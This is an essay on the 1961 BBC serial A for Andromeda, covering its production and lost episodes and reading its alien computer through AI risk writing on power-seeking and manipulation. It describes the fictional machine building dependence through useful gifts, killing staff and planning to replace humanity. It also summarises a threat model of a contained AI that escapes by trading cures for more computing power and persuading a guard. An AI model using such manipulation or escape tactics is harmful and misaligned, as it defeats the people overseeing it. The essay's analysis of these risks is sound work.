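# The Alien Computer in A for Andromeda as an Early Manipulative Machine

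## The serial, its authors and what survives of it

*A for Andromeda* is a science fiction serial that the BBC broadcast in seven weekly episodes from 3 October to 14 November 1961. The astronomer Fred Hoyle devised the story and the television writer John Elliot scripted it. In the story, British scientists pick up a radio signal from space containing instructions for a computer far more advanced than any on Earth, and they build it. The computer then pursues goals its builders did not choose. It gives them knowledge they badly want, acts among them through an artificial woman called Andromeda, and turns on the people who try to stop it.

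Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now worry that AI systems might manipulate people, steering their choices by exploiting or bypassing their judgement, with or without lying. The serial showed a mass audience a machine of that kind decades before the problem became a field of research. How closely the machine matches the modern concern depends on plot details that are unusually hard to establish, because the BBC threw most of the serial away.

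### Hoyle, Elliot and Project Ozma

Hoyle (1915–2001) was a leading astronomer and a well-known broadcaster. He held the Plumian professorship at Cambridge from 1958 to 1972, according to the American Institute of Physics's archive record *Sir Fred Hoyle papers, 1920-1999*. He helped explain how stars make the chemical elements, and he coined the name "Big Bang" for a theory of the universe that he rejected. His first novel, *The Black Cloud* (1957), is about a cloud of interstellar gas that threatens the Earth.

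Elliot (1918–1997) came from documentary film. According to his CV, in the British Entertainment History Project's *John Elliot*, he joined BBC television in 1949, wrote and produced its first film series, *War in the Air*, and was Assistant Head of the Script Department in 1961–62, the years of the Andromeda serials.

Norman James, a BBC designer, brought Hoyle and Elliot together. James wanted to become a producer and asked Hoyle for the rights to his second novel, *Ossian's Ride*, but learned that Hoyle was interested in writing an original story for television. James, Elliot and a script editor then went to hear it. We Are Cult's *Sixty Years Of ‘A for Andromeda’* places the meeting in a Cambridge pub, where Hoyle spent a couple of hours explaining the plot.

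Hoyle drew his inspiration from Project Ozma, one of the first experiments to search for radio signals from other civilisations, which the American astronomer Frank Drake began in 1960. In Hoyle's story, such a signal arrives, scientists manage to read it, and a government has to decide whether to build what it describes. The BBC offered 250 guineas for the idea in June 1960. Hoyle replied that his own computations suggested 1,000, and they settled on 700.

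Elliot drafted the scripts in March and April 1961 for 30-minute episodes, then had to stretch them to 45 minutes. When a publisher, Souvenir Press, asked about a book of the serial, he answered that the concept was Hoyle's but that the characterisation, dialogue and plot structure were his own. He stood to gain a contract by saying so, but other evidence supports his claim. Hoyle insisted that Elliot write most of the book of the sequel. A reviewer at the site Oikofuge finds the narrative voice of the 1962 novelisation quite different from that of Hoyle's solo novels, and credits Elliot with the writing, although Hoyle's name stands first on the cover. So Hoyle conceived the computer that arrives as a radio message and proves dangerous, while Elliot devised most of what the machine and its agent do and say from scene to scene. Hoyle had imagined Andromeda as an androgynous figure, but Elliot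 made her a young woman, a change that matters a good deal for the theme of manipulation. Julie Christie, then a drama student, played Andromeda in her first major role.

The serial was popular, and its audience rose from 7.5 million viewers for the first episode to 12.9 million by the end. Reviews were mixed. The reviewer in *The Times* thought the serial had started well, while Forster (1961), in *Fair Coz*, his television column in *The Spectator*, called the production of the second episode "desperately slow and heavy-handed" and blamed Elliot's dramatisation more than Hoyle's idea. Viewers surveyed by the BBC also complained that the serial was slow and used too many scientific terms, though they warmed to the story as it went on.

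### The plot in outline

The serial is set in 1970, when a giant radio telescope is about to open at Bouldershaw Fell in the north of England. Professor Reinhart heads the project. During tests the telescope picks up a signal (the message) from the direction of Andromeda, and the young scientist John Fleming works out that its unseen senders have described a computer. The government has the machine built at Thorness, a fictional military base in Scotland. A colleague of Fleming's sells secrets to Intel, an international business cartel with no connection to the later chip company, and dies while fleeing the security agent Judy Adamson.

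The computer questions its builders about life on Earth, then prints instructions for making living cells. The biologist Madeleine Dawnay follows them and grows a one-eyed creature, Cyclops. Fleming wants the work stopped, but nobody in authority listens. The computer kills an assistant, Christine, and supplies the plan for a human embryo, which grows within months into a woman with Christine's face, called Andromeda, or Andre. Through her it gives Britain an anti-missile weapon and a healing enzyme. The military takes over, and Fleming loses his access.

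A corrupted enzyme formula strikes down Dawnay and her staff, and Andromeda tries to kill Fleming. He then wrecks the computer with an axe. Andromeda, free of its control, burns the copies of the message. She escapes with Fleming to a nearby island and apparently drowns in a cave, but she returns in a sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough* (1962).

Each episode opened with a short scene of Reinhart looking back on these events in a television interview. Viewers therefore knew, as they watched the builders make their decisions, that at least one builder would later have to account for what happened.

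### The message and the machine

The novelisation gives the clearest account of the message's contents. *The Computer*, a web page of annotated extracts from the book, quotes the scene in which Fleming explains the message to officials in Whitehall. The message has three sections, which correspond to what we would now call hardware, software and input. The first is "a mathematical requirement which can be interpreted as a design". The second is the program, which Fleming calls the order code. The third is data, "information sent for the machine to work on".

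Fleming's correction of himself over the first section matters because a mathematical requirement specifies what a machine must be able to do and leaves engineers to find suitable parts. The senders therefore did not need to know what components or materials people on Earth had. The builders apply their own ingenuity to that first section, but they write none of the program and choose none of the original data. Once the machine is running, they add information by answering its questions.

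In a passage from the novelisation that Oikofuge quotes, a minister asks whether it is likely that beings with no previous contact have sent plans for a kind of machine that people already happen to have. Fleming objects that nobody on Earth has such a machine. The minister replies that people have "the type, if not the model", and when he presses his point, Fleming says only that it is what happened. The whole plot depends on this coincidence, because a society without computers could have done nothing with the message, and one with machines as good as the senders' would have had little reason to build another.

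The figures for the computer's speed and size also come from the novelisation. Fleming says that the newest machines on Earth "still work in microseconds", or millionths of a second, and that this one must work in "milli-microseconds", or billionths. Later he describes the memory to Judy Adamson. It sits in a vacuum within a degree or two of absolute zero. Layers half a thousandth of an inch thick carry switching circuits on barely visible spots of metal. The layers make up a core, a cube three metres on each side with "several millions of millions" of circuits, and the machine has six cores. When Adamson asks whether a circuit is equivalent to a brain cell, Fleming says "If you like" and adds that the machine is faster and more efficient than a human brain, and much bigger.

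*The Computer* works out what this amounts to. Six cores give about 4 × 10¹³ circuits. The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes: packed into cubes of that size in layers of that thickness, each circuit would take up a spot roughly half a millimetre across, which fits Fleming's description. A respectable supercomputer of the 1960s had its own building and a 24-hour staff, ran at perhaps a million instructions per second, and had about a million bytes of main memory. If each of the fictional circuits stores one bit, the computer at Thorness holds about five terabytes, or five million times as much. (The novelisation is vague here. Fleming is talking about memory, but a "gate circuit" sounds more like a part that processes.)

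The comparison with the brain is weaker because it depends on counting neurons. By the same page's figure of some 20 billion neurons, the computer has about two thousand times as many parts as the brain. But a neuron connects to several thousand others on average, and a brain has 10¹⁴ or more of these connections, or synapses, which is more than the number of parts in the computer.

The computer's speed and storage are now ordinary. Processors with clock cycles of a billionth of a second became common around 2000, and anyone can buy a hard drive that holds five terabytes. The danger of the computer at Thorness must therefore lie mainly in the program, the second section of the message, which the novelisation's figures don't describe.

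### What survives

The BBC junked its copies of the serial after broadcast, a common practice at the time. Only the sixth episode, "The Face of the Tiger", still exists as a nearly complete film. A private collector gave the BBC a 16mm print in 2005, which lacks the opening interview with Reinhart. A full soundtrack of the seventh episode, "The Last Mystery", also survives, recorded at home from the broadcast. It reached the BBC late in 2006, according to *With John Elliot*, a page on the website of Hoyle's estate. The same page lists three reels of film from that episode, while We Are Cult mentions only the final reel.

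A few short clips remain of the first three episodes. No footage survives of the fourth or fifth, a serious loss because the fifth introduces Andromeda. *The Murderer*, the British Film Institute's record for the fifth episode, confirms that the institute's archive holds no film or video of it. Tele-snaps, which are photographs of a television screen taken during transmission, exist for all seven episodes. The director, Michael Hayes, kept a set, and a 2006 DVD combines them with the surviving footage and captions that explain the plot. The DVD also includes the shooting scripts, which are the best guide to the dialogue of the lost episodes but cannot show what the actors and director did with it.

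Beyond this, knowledge of the story comes from three kinds of text. The oldest are the synopses in *Radio Times*, the BBC's listings magazine. They have authority because they date from the weeks of broadcast, but they are only a few sentences long and were written to attract viewers. The synopsis for the first episode, in the BFI's *The Message*, sets the scene in 1970 and says only that "something unexpected" interrupts the tests. The synopsis for the fifth, in the BBC's *A for Andromeda*, is more useful because it retells the preceding events and gives the computer a motive for killing Christine, whose death some later accounts describe as an accident.

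The novelisation is much fuller and comes from one of the two authors, but it is not a record of the broadcast. Elliot delivered the manuscript on 28 September 1961, five days before the first episode aired, and he followed his original half-hour scripts more closely than the longer ones the actors performed. Either version may therefore contain events that the other lacks.

Later summaries need the most careful checking. Vineyard's (2022) appreciative review, *A for Andromeda and Andromeda Breakthrough*, counts six episodes and gets several names wrong, including Christine's, while Oikofuge counts eight episodes. Marcus (2018) says in *A for Andromeda* that only about 11 minutes survive, though the BBC had held the sixth episode for thirteen years by then.

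Summaries of the story also disagree about where the message comes from. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *A for Andromeda* gives the source as the Andromeda Galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away. The web synopsis *A for Andromeda* names the same galaxy but puts the senders 200 light years away, which would place them well inside our own. Time's review of the novelisation gives the distance as "a thousand million million miles", or about 170 light years, and refers to the constellation. In the book at least, the senders therefore seem to be fairly close to us, in the direction of that constellation.

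The two remakes cannot settle such questions because both are new productions. Italian television made one in the early 1970s and the BBC made the other in 2006. The BBC's version drops much of the plot and changes the ending.

The differences between the versions matter more for the computer's conduct than for the astronomy. Accounts of the corrupted enzyme, for example, differ on whom the machine meant to harm and whether anyone died. A claim about what the computer intended may be true of the book but false of the broadcast, so where the versions differ, any description of an event has to name the version it comes from.

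## Whose goals the computer pursues

As soon as the builders switch the computer on, it begins to question them. TheTVDB, an online episode guide, describes a session in which the computer asks questions and Fleming and his colleagues answer. According to a review of the novelisation in a Caltech magazine, under the heading *Books*, the machine first prints figures that the scientists recognise as the relative spacings of the hydrogen atom's energy levels. They feed this information back in, and the machine prints a description of the structure of carbon, and then of protein molecules.

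Hydrogen is a sensible starting point for strangers because it is the simplest atom, it behaves the same way everywhere, and the relative spacings of its energy levels do not depend on anyone's units. The energy of level *n* is proportional to −1/*n*², so the step from the first level to the second is 3/4 of a fixed quantity and the step from the second to the third is 5/36 of it, a ratio of 5.4 in any units. The builders show that they have understood by returning the figures. The later questions serve a different purpose, because the machine learns from the answers what living things on this planet are made of.

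A machine that behaves like this seems to have "its own goals", but the phrase can mean three things. The machine might have formed the goals itself, the senders might have written them into its program, or they might be intermediate goals, which the machine adopts because they help it reach its final ones. Learning the local biochemistry is most likely an intermediate goal, since a machine that aimed to help people would need that knowledge as much as one that aimed to replace them.

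Little suggests that the computer formed its final goal itself. Nicoll (2018) writes in *Static Connection* that the plan in the novelisation is to replace humans with the computer's creator, and that Andromeda frankly tells Fleming so. This suggests that the goal came from the senders. A line from the serial, quoted on the fan wiki Tropedia, is less clear: "Our intelligence is going to take over and yours is going to die." The word "our" could include the senders, or mean only the computer and Andromeda.

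### Fleming's argument and the case for carrying on

Fleming suspects the machine long before anyone admits to him that there is a plan. He argues that strangers designed it, that they presumably had a reason for going to great trouble to transmit the message, and that the people who built the machine do not know that reason.

He also thinks that the computer asks for more than it needs for its tasks. The builders want a very fast calculating machine and some idea of what the message is for, and neither requires them to explain the chemistry of life on Earth. The computer also has two terminals that can carry very high voltages, and the web synopsis *A for Andromeda* reports that Fleming suspects they are there to communicate directly with brains.

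His last premise is that the steps fit one plan. Knowledge of proteins lets the computer specify a cell. The cells lead to Cyclops, which has an eye, and then to Andromeda, who can talk. Nicoll describes this as the computer making itself a more effective ambassador. Each step could pass for ordinary biological research, but by the end the computer, which at first could only print, has a representative among the people who run it.

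The case for continuing to work with the computer is stronger than the story's sympathy for Fleming suggests. The senders of the message could be friendly. As Nicoll points out, Hoyle and Elliot were writing when astronomers such as Drake had just begun to search for signals, and people could reasonably imagine civilisations too far apart to do anything but communicate peacefully. The computer's questions are not sinister in themselves, because a machine that knows nothing of its surroundings has to ask before it can be useful. A patient teacher would also begin with hydrogen and work up to living things. Dawnay, a biologist, could fairly say that the way to find out what instructions for a cell produce is to follow them in a laboratory.

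Stopping would also mean giving up inventions that offer Britain a way out of depending on the United States for its defence. Vineyard describes a Prime Minister and a military who see the machine as a means to rebuild the country's lost glories. A British refusal would not prevent others from building the machine. Fleming's colleague Dennis Bridger, who sells secrets, has passed the code to Intel, and in the sequel Intel helps to build a second computer from it. A government that expects a rival to build the machine has some reason to build it first, on a guarded base where its own scientists can watch it and cut the power.

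Nicoll thinks much worse of these ministers, who in his view might accept the extermination of humanity if it were due after their own deaths. Whatever their motives, the weak point in their argument is the assumption that the builders will still be able to cut the power later. Collecting the benefits and keeping watch makes sense if that is true. But if every step makes the machine harder to stop, the time to act is early, when the evidence against it is weakest. Fleming therefore only has to show that nobody can rule out that the senders are hostile, and that proof may come too late to use.

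### Why the senders need a machine that decides for itself

The biologist Richard Dawkins discussed the novelisation in chapter 4 of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He thought Hoyle and Elliot had left readers to work out the most important scientific point behind the story, which is that the senders are too far away to control events on Earth.

Dawkins puts them 200 light years away, so a message that arrives in 1970 left in 1770. If the builders had replied at once with a question, it would have reached the senders in 2170, and the answer would have come back in 2370, 400 years after the question. Fleming takes his axe to the computer in 1972. The earliest that the senders could learn that anyone had built it is therefore about two centuries after its destruction. (At the novelisation's distance of roughly 170 light years, a question and its answer take 340 years. From the Andromeda Galaxy they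 would take five million.)

The delay also limits what the senders could know when they wrote the message. In 1770 the most recent light to reach them from Earth had left it in 1570. They could not have known that anyone here would one day have electricity, let alone what sort of animal would build their machine. This gives the computer an innocent reason for its questions and weakens Fleming's second premise. The senders also could not have known that their work was done when they stopped transmitting. The transmission stops reaching Earth some time before Fleming wrecks the computer, but at that distance they must have stopped sending it around 1772.

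Dawkins argued that because the senders could not steer the machine, they had to program it in advance to make its own decisions. He compared it to a chess program. The programmer cannot supply a move for every position, so he gives the program rules and general advice, and then has to let it play. The senders' program needed to be much more flexible and better at absorbing local information, because it had to work on any planet with advanced technology. Dawkins used the story to explain genes. They act by controlling protein production, which is far too slow to get an animal away from a predator, so they build a brain that can react in a fraction of a second.

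On this reading, others set the computer's final goal, but the computer decides for itself how to reach it. Nobody in 1770 could have written an instruction to win over the British government with an anti-missile weapon. The computer has to work out that Britain has a government, and that this government fears missiles and will protect a machine that can stop them. Even an entirely loyal computer would therefore have to choose its own intermediate goals.

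### A machine faithful to its makers

If the computer is loyal to the aliens who designed it, the story is arguably less about AI going wrong than about an invasion in which the invaders send a machine in their place. The blog review *Fred Hoyle & John Elliot. A is for Andromeda (1962)* (2013) argues that a society which invests in messages to the rest of the universe is as likely to want to reproduce itself as to announce that it exists. Nicoll finds the method quite reasonable for anyone who wants to invade another world. AI researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, but the aliens may have got exactly what they wanted. A closer modern comparison would be software in which somebody has planted a hidden function.

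The objection is right that the goals have different origins. A company that trains an AI system today worries that training has produced goals nobody chose, whereas somebody may well have chosen the computer's goals. But the computer's builders are in much the same position as a company whose training has gone wrong. They run and depend on a very capable machine, and they cannot tell from its program what its goals are.

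The year before the serial, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the designer's side of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people who start a machine and cannot effectively interfere with it afterwards had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He was thinking of machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. One of his examples, quoted in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, is a machine that plays war games. If the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the nation's survival to gain "a nominal victory on points".

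Wiener's warning applies better to the senders than to the builders, who put no purpose into the computer. The senders did, and distance, rather than the speed Wiener described, prevented them from correcting it. They may have wanted a colony, or they may have wanted a friendly exchange of knowledge that their program pursued in a way they would have hated. The first serial's plot doesn't reveal which, because the senders never appear and never receive a report.

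Wiener also argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that these qualities are not fully compatible. The computer has this problem with Andromeda. The blog review points out that when the computer copied the dead Christine, it also gave its servant human feelings, which let her disobey it and help Fleming. The artificial agent that departs from its designer's wishes in this story is therefore Andromeda, whom the computer designed.

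### Different goals, similar steps

Whatever its final goal, the computer needs information, electricity and people who will protect it. Later writers turned this observation into a general argument about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, keep its goal from being altered and acquire resources, unless its designers take care to prevent this. Even a chess-playing machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

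Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), used the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. He also argued that a very intelligent system could have more or less any final goal, so nobody should expect intelligence alone to make a machine kind. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), was concerned with systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. He broke the danger into six premises and multiplied their probabilities, which gave about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent.

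The computer at Thorness fits Carlsmith's description well once its questions have been answered. The general argument would have helped Fleming, who keeps trying to work out what the senders want. If power is useful for many goals, he can expect the machine to seek it even if he doesn't know its goal. The plot is not evidence that real machines would behave this way, because Hoyle and Elliot invented the computer's behavior.

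Philosophers have since questioned how much the argument predicts. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found some bias towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open, but no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim about power, but argued that one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He thought the argument more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

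Tarsney's exception covers the computer, which has no equal on Earth until Intel's copy starts working. His difficulty also applies. Creating Andromeda lets the computer speak and act through her, but it also makes the computer's plans depend on someone who can change sides. Whether that counts as a gain in power depends on what the computer needs done.

### The sequel's explanation

The BBC's 1962 sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, gives the senders a different purpose. Intel and Azaran, a fictional oil state in the Middle East, have built a second computer but cannot get it to work, so Intel kidnaps Fleming and Andromeda. According to The Silver Scream's review of the second episode, Dawnay is already there to help a poor country with its farming and does not seem worried by the machine. Fleming still believes it is evil and wonders whether they could use programming to convince it that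 they are on its side.

Meanwhile, a bacterium from Thorness is spreading through the oceans and removing nitrogen from the air. Air pressure falls and violent storms begin. A Danish reader's review on LibraryThing mentions a forecast that humanity has a year at most. The reviewer and Tropedia both treat the bacterium as one of the first computer's tricks, while Muddled Ramblings' *Andromeda Breakthrough* (2011) blames scientists who made unknown organisms from alien instructions and poured the samples down the drain. The two accounts are compatible if the computer supplied the design and people released the bacterium. Andromeda and the second computer then help produce the remedy.

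Late in the story, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Andromeda Breakthrough, The*, the senders turn out to be doing "social engineering" on other worlds by giving them "salutary shocks". They do this because species that live around yellow stars tend to wipe themselves out with nuclear weapons or by other means. Tropedia adds that the computer tries to set up a world dictatorship to prevent such self-destruction, and that Andromeda reveals the first computer was brutal on purpose, so that people would take control of it and of their own future. These two aims are hard to combine, because people can take control only if the computer fails to rule them.

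People do take charge in the end. Another LibraryThing reviewer recounts that Fleming nearly destroys the second computer but decides against it. According to the Danish review, he has Andromeda reset it after she shows him the senders, motionless figures on a planet under a blue sun. If "reset" means that she clears the senders' program, people gain control by removing the machine's purpose and keeping its abilities. That doesn't settle which people will be in control, since Intel's man Kaufman had meant to demand Britain's obedience in exchange for the remedy. The Silver Scream reports that in the last episode Dawnay urges the President of Azaran to offer the remedy as a gift through the United Nations.

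Critics have not liked the explanation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it implausible. Oikofuge considers it an unconvincing revision of the first story, a "contrived twist" that serves a moral message about science and scientists. The Scottish weather is already getting worse in the first novel, which is some evidence that Elliot planned ahead, and Oikofuge wonders how much of the sequel he had in mind when he wrote it. But the weather foreshadows only the disaster, not the senders' benevolence. The first computer kills Christine, and in the novelisation its agent tells Fleming that humans are to be replaced. To fit the sequel, all of this has to be a performance staged by senders who would not know for two centuries whether it had saved anyone.

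## How the computer gains influence: useful knowledge and a human-seeming body

The computer at Thorness cannot move, and for most of the story the people around it could cut its power, but they keep choosing to leave it on. It supplies knowledge that Britain badly wants through Andromeda, who looks and talks like a person. She exists before most of this knowledge arrives, but the knowledge is easier to follow if described separately.

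### Missiles, an enzyme and a trade deal

According to The Sci Fi Freak Site, unknown vehicles appear in orbit around the Earth towards the end of the fifth episode. In the sixth, the American general Vandenberg says that "somebody in the East" is flying missiles over their heads to show the world that nobody there can intercept them, according to lines quoted on a fan wiki's page for that episode. The Ministry of Defence turns to Thorness for help. Andromeda and the computer design an interceptor, which brings down one of the missiles. The others go away, and Andromeda becomes something of a heroine.

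Starburst's review of the novelisation gives the other countries a different motive for threatening Britain: fear of the alien technology it now owns. If that is right, the computer protects Britain from a danger that its own presence created. Vandenberg's explanation doesn't involve the computer. Under either explanation, Britain gains a defence that it did not get from Washington, and its officials grow arrogant towards the Americans, as Tropedia notes.

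If the computer supplied only one interceptor design, the government could keep the blueprints and switch the machine off. But a rival that has lost a missile will try to build a better one, and only the computer is likely to be able to design a defence against it. The web synopsis *A for Andromeda* also mentions work on economic problems, without details. This work could make the government more dependent on the machine than any weapon would, because the government would need economic advice continually.

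The healing enzyme starts as a repair. In the novelisation, as Nicoll tells it, the computer burns Andromeda's hands to punish her and then has to provide a salve for them. In the broadcast the burns follow a challenge to the machine by Fleming. Either way, officials see a medical miracle that they can sell. (A corrupted version of the formula later does a great deal of harm.)

The buyer is Intel, which set out to kill Adamson and a colleague in the second episode. The fan wiki describes a deal for the rights to the enzyme, while The Silver Scream describes a broader one, in which Intel markets any discovery the computer makes. Only the broader deal makes Intel dependent on keeping the computer running. The Sci Fi Freak Site's reviewer finds it "chillingly plausible" that the government does business with people who recently tried to kill its staff.

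When the builders first switched the computer on, stopping would have meant wasting an expensive building and some embarrassment. By the end of the sixth episode, Britain would lose its best hope against the next missile, a new medicine, help with the economy and an agreement with a powerful company. Fleming's warning is no less reasonable, but each of the computer's successes has made it harder to act on. He sees this himself and remarks to Andromeda that she is becoming indispensable. She tells him to be careful what he says, and when he asks whether that is a threat, she says yes.

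### Would the builders accept the help if they knew its purpose?

The interceptor hits its target and the original enzyme heals, so the computer need not have lied about either, but it may still be manipulating the builders. One way to tell is to ask whether they would accept the help if they knew why the computer was offering it. A shop's free samples pass this test because customers know the shop hopes to sell them something and take the samples anyway.

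One test of manipulation is whether people would still accept the computer's gifts if they knew their purpose. The gifts fail this test, at least for the scientists. Dawnay follows the machine's instructions for most of the story but turns against it once she is convinced that it is dangerous. The ministers are a harder case. If they are as selfish as Nicoll thinks, knowing the purpose would not change their decision, so by this test they are the computer's partners and have not been manipulated. The test therefore has to include the people who will bear the consequences, and nobody asks the British public about a secret project on a military base.

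Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) has a similar plot but the opposite outcome. Astronomers receive instructions for a machine, and nobody knows what it does. Some people fear that it is a weapon or the work of the devil. It carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the senders and then brings them home. The builders are as ignorant of the machine's purpose as the builders at Thorness, but the senders did not manipulate anyone, because most of the builders would have built it even if they had known what it was for.

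The test can thus distinguish the two cases afterwards, but it cannot help a government decide what to do when the plans arrive. Sagan's characters rely instead on the argument that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth, according to Turchin in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. This offers some reassurance that the plans are not for a bomb, but it is less reassuring if the sender wants to use the planet or is too far away to attack it by any other means.

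Unlike Sagan's transporter, which has a fixed function, the computer at Thorness learns about the people around it and can choose what to offer them next. This gives its builders one clue that Sagan's builders lack.

### How the plot became a risk argument

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has produced a small literature on the danger of receiving a message, and Turchin begins his paper with Hoyle's story. He also summarises a scenario from *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which people download an intelligent program from space that promises its owner new opportunities. After fooling its hosts, the program makes millions of copies of itself, destroys the hosts and uses the planet's resources to send "child" copies to other worlds.

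Sending copies onwards is an addition to Hoyle's plot, and it gives Turchin his most interesting argument. A message that makes its recipients build new transmitters goes out from more and more places, while an honest message goes out only from the civilisation that wrote it, so a civilisation that picks up a signal is more likely to pick up the kind that spreads. The reasoning is sound if such messages succeed often enough to spread, but nobody has any evidence about how often they would.

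The physicist Richard Carrigan worried that a signal might infect computers directly. Programmers objected that aliens could not write a virus for machines they had never seen. Carrigan later suggested that a signal might contain bait to make people build a dangerous device. His suggestion and Hoyle's plot both avoid the objection because people do the translating themselves. The amount of data is no great obstacle either, since Carrigan put the size of a human mind at about a gigabyte, which would take roughly two and a half years to arrive at 100 bits per second.

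Turchin lists four kinds of bait:

- an offer of help with medicine or energy, from senders who lie about the program's goals
- a promise of power over other recipients, which starts a race to build the machine
- a warning of some enemy, with plans for an installation that the recipients must build to join an alliance
- access to a galactic network, for which they must build a better receiver containing computers

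The enzyme resembles Turchin's bait of help, and the interceptor combines his baits of power and protection. But Turchin's baits are part of the message, so senders who know nothing about their audience have to make them very general. The message in the novelisation promises nothing, and curiosity and rivalry are enough to get the computer built. The computer works out what to offer only after questioning its builders, and then it delivers. An interceptor that has just worked is much harder for a government to argue against than a promise, which it can check and find empty.

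Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, asked whether precautions could make an alien message safe. They imagined a message containing an artificial intelligence that introduces itself as a friendly galactic library. A government runs it in secret on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10 per cent more computing capacity. Accepting begins a trade with no obvious place to stop, even if the first exchange seems a good bargain. The cure might be blueprints for tiny robots that nobody understands. The AI might tell a guard whose daughter is dying that it can save her. If word gets out, people may demand the AI's release on religious or ethical grounds.

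From this they concluded that the AI will eventually get out, because it has some chance of escape in every period. If the chance were a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of escape within a century would be about 63 per cent. The conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying above some minimum. If the guards improved quickly enough, or used the bombs, the AI might never escape.

Fleming's government makes a worse bargain than the imaginary guards on the Moon, who are at least told what they must give in return and can refuse. The computer at Thorness gives Britain the interceptor and needs only to be left running, which officials would not recognise as giving it anything in return.

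### Replies from SETI researchers

Most people in SETI do not think this is a reason to stop listening. Seth Shostak, a prominent SETI astronomer, told Turchin that he knew of the risk but did not consider it serious. Even Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. That is hard to reconcile with their own statement that nobody can assess the technical risks of a complex message beforehand.

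Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, gave a more careful answer to Cooper (2026) in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*. He called the concern legitimate but said much depends on the signal. A plain tone carries no content and can't hurt anyone. Researchers might study a download in quarantine, cut off from outside networks, though he thought some risk of a connection would probably always remain. He added that the program might be something like a large language model, which could teach people a great deal about the civilisation that sent it. Garrett is leading a revision of the principles that SETI researchers follow after a detection. The draft calls for secure storage of the data but does not directly address the danger of running it.

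Cooper compares the risk to crossing a road, which people do every day without much thought. The comparison is weak, because people know roughly how often pedestrians are hurt, and one accident does not endanger everyone else. Cooper is more persuasive on secrecy. He thinks the greatest danger may be that countries fight over the information or hoard it, and he wants several observatories to receive the signal so that no country can hoard it. Turchin, however, wants the discoverers to keep the signal secret, because someone will always be lured into acting on it. Secrecy at Thorness has the drawbacks of both policies, because it shuts out critics who might have supported Fleming and does not stop Bridger from selling the code.

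These replies mostly defend listening, to which Fleming has no objection. His quarrel is with building the machine and then following its instructions.

### Dependence without a plot

The story makes Britain's growing reliance on the computer look like the machine's strategy. Useful tools can have a similar effect without any strategy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

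The drop probably happened because doctors who had grown used to the AI looked less carefully without it. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors did become less careful, switching the tool off left patients worse off than if the hospitals had never bought it.

Britain in the serial could not lose its skill at intercepting these missiles, because it never had any. It depends on the computer because it has no other supplier. But the Polish result makes the government's behaviour easier to believe. It also makes Fleming's task harder, because he would see growing reliance on the computer whether it was plotting against its builders or was just very good at its job. According to Tropedia, greed and conflict extend the machine's influence more effectively than its power to brainwash people.

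### Cyclops, Christine and Andromeda

The computer's first attempt at a body is Cyclops. The Silver Scream describes it as an amoeba-like creature the size of a sheep, and viewers saw only its eye at the window of a tank. It cannot talk, and the *Radio Times* synopsis in the BFI record calls the computer's communication with it "haphazard and unsatisfactory". Fleming, the machine's chief opponent, suggests an electrical connection between the two against his better judgement, but even this does not work well enough.

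Christine dies next, at the computer's exposed high-voltage terminals. Accounts disagree about whether the computer meant to kill her. The Medium Is Not Enough's *Event review* (2006) calls her death an accident, and We Are Cult says that the computer killed her inadvertently while studying her. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that she acted under hypnosis by Cyclops, the computer or both. According to Nicoll, the machine in the novelisation scans her destructively. The *Radio Times* synopsis says that the computer, trying to learn more about humanity, "compels" her to take hold of the terminal.

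The synopsis is the best evidence for what was broadcast, and it rules out an ordinary accident in which Christine touches the wrong piece of equipment. It does not show that the computer wanted her dead. The simplest reading that fits most of the accounts is that the computer wanted the information in her body and killed her by taking it. It is unclear whether the computer foresaw her death. The people at Thorness dismiss the death as an accident, which may be why some later summaries call it one.

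A 2014 Goodreads review under the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objects that a really intelligent machine would not kill people so early, but would be very friendly and lull them into a false sense of security. The killing does little to hinder the computer, because the builders carry on and follow its next instructions. But the computer could hardly have counted on that, and the killing gives Fleming a much better reason to distrust it.

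Those instructions produce Andromeda, who looks like Christine but has blonde hair. She communicates with the computer through the same terminals that killed Christine. Once she can do this, the computer no longer needs Cyclops and kills it.

### What a human form adds

Before Andromeda, the computer had to wait for its builders to interpret printed figures. Through her, officials can ask a question and get an answer in English. She can notice who is hostile and warn Fleming to be careful. She can also take part in dealings with the government, which would be difficult for a creature in a tank.

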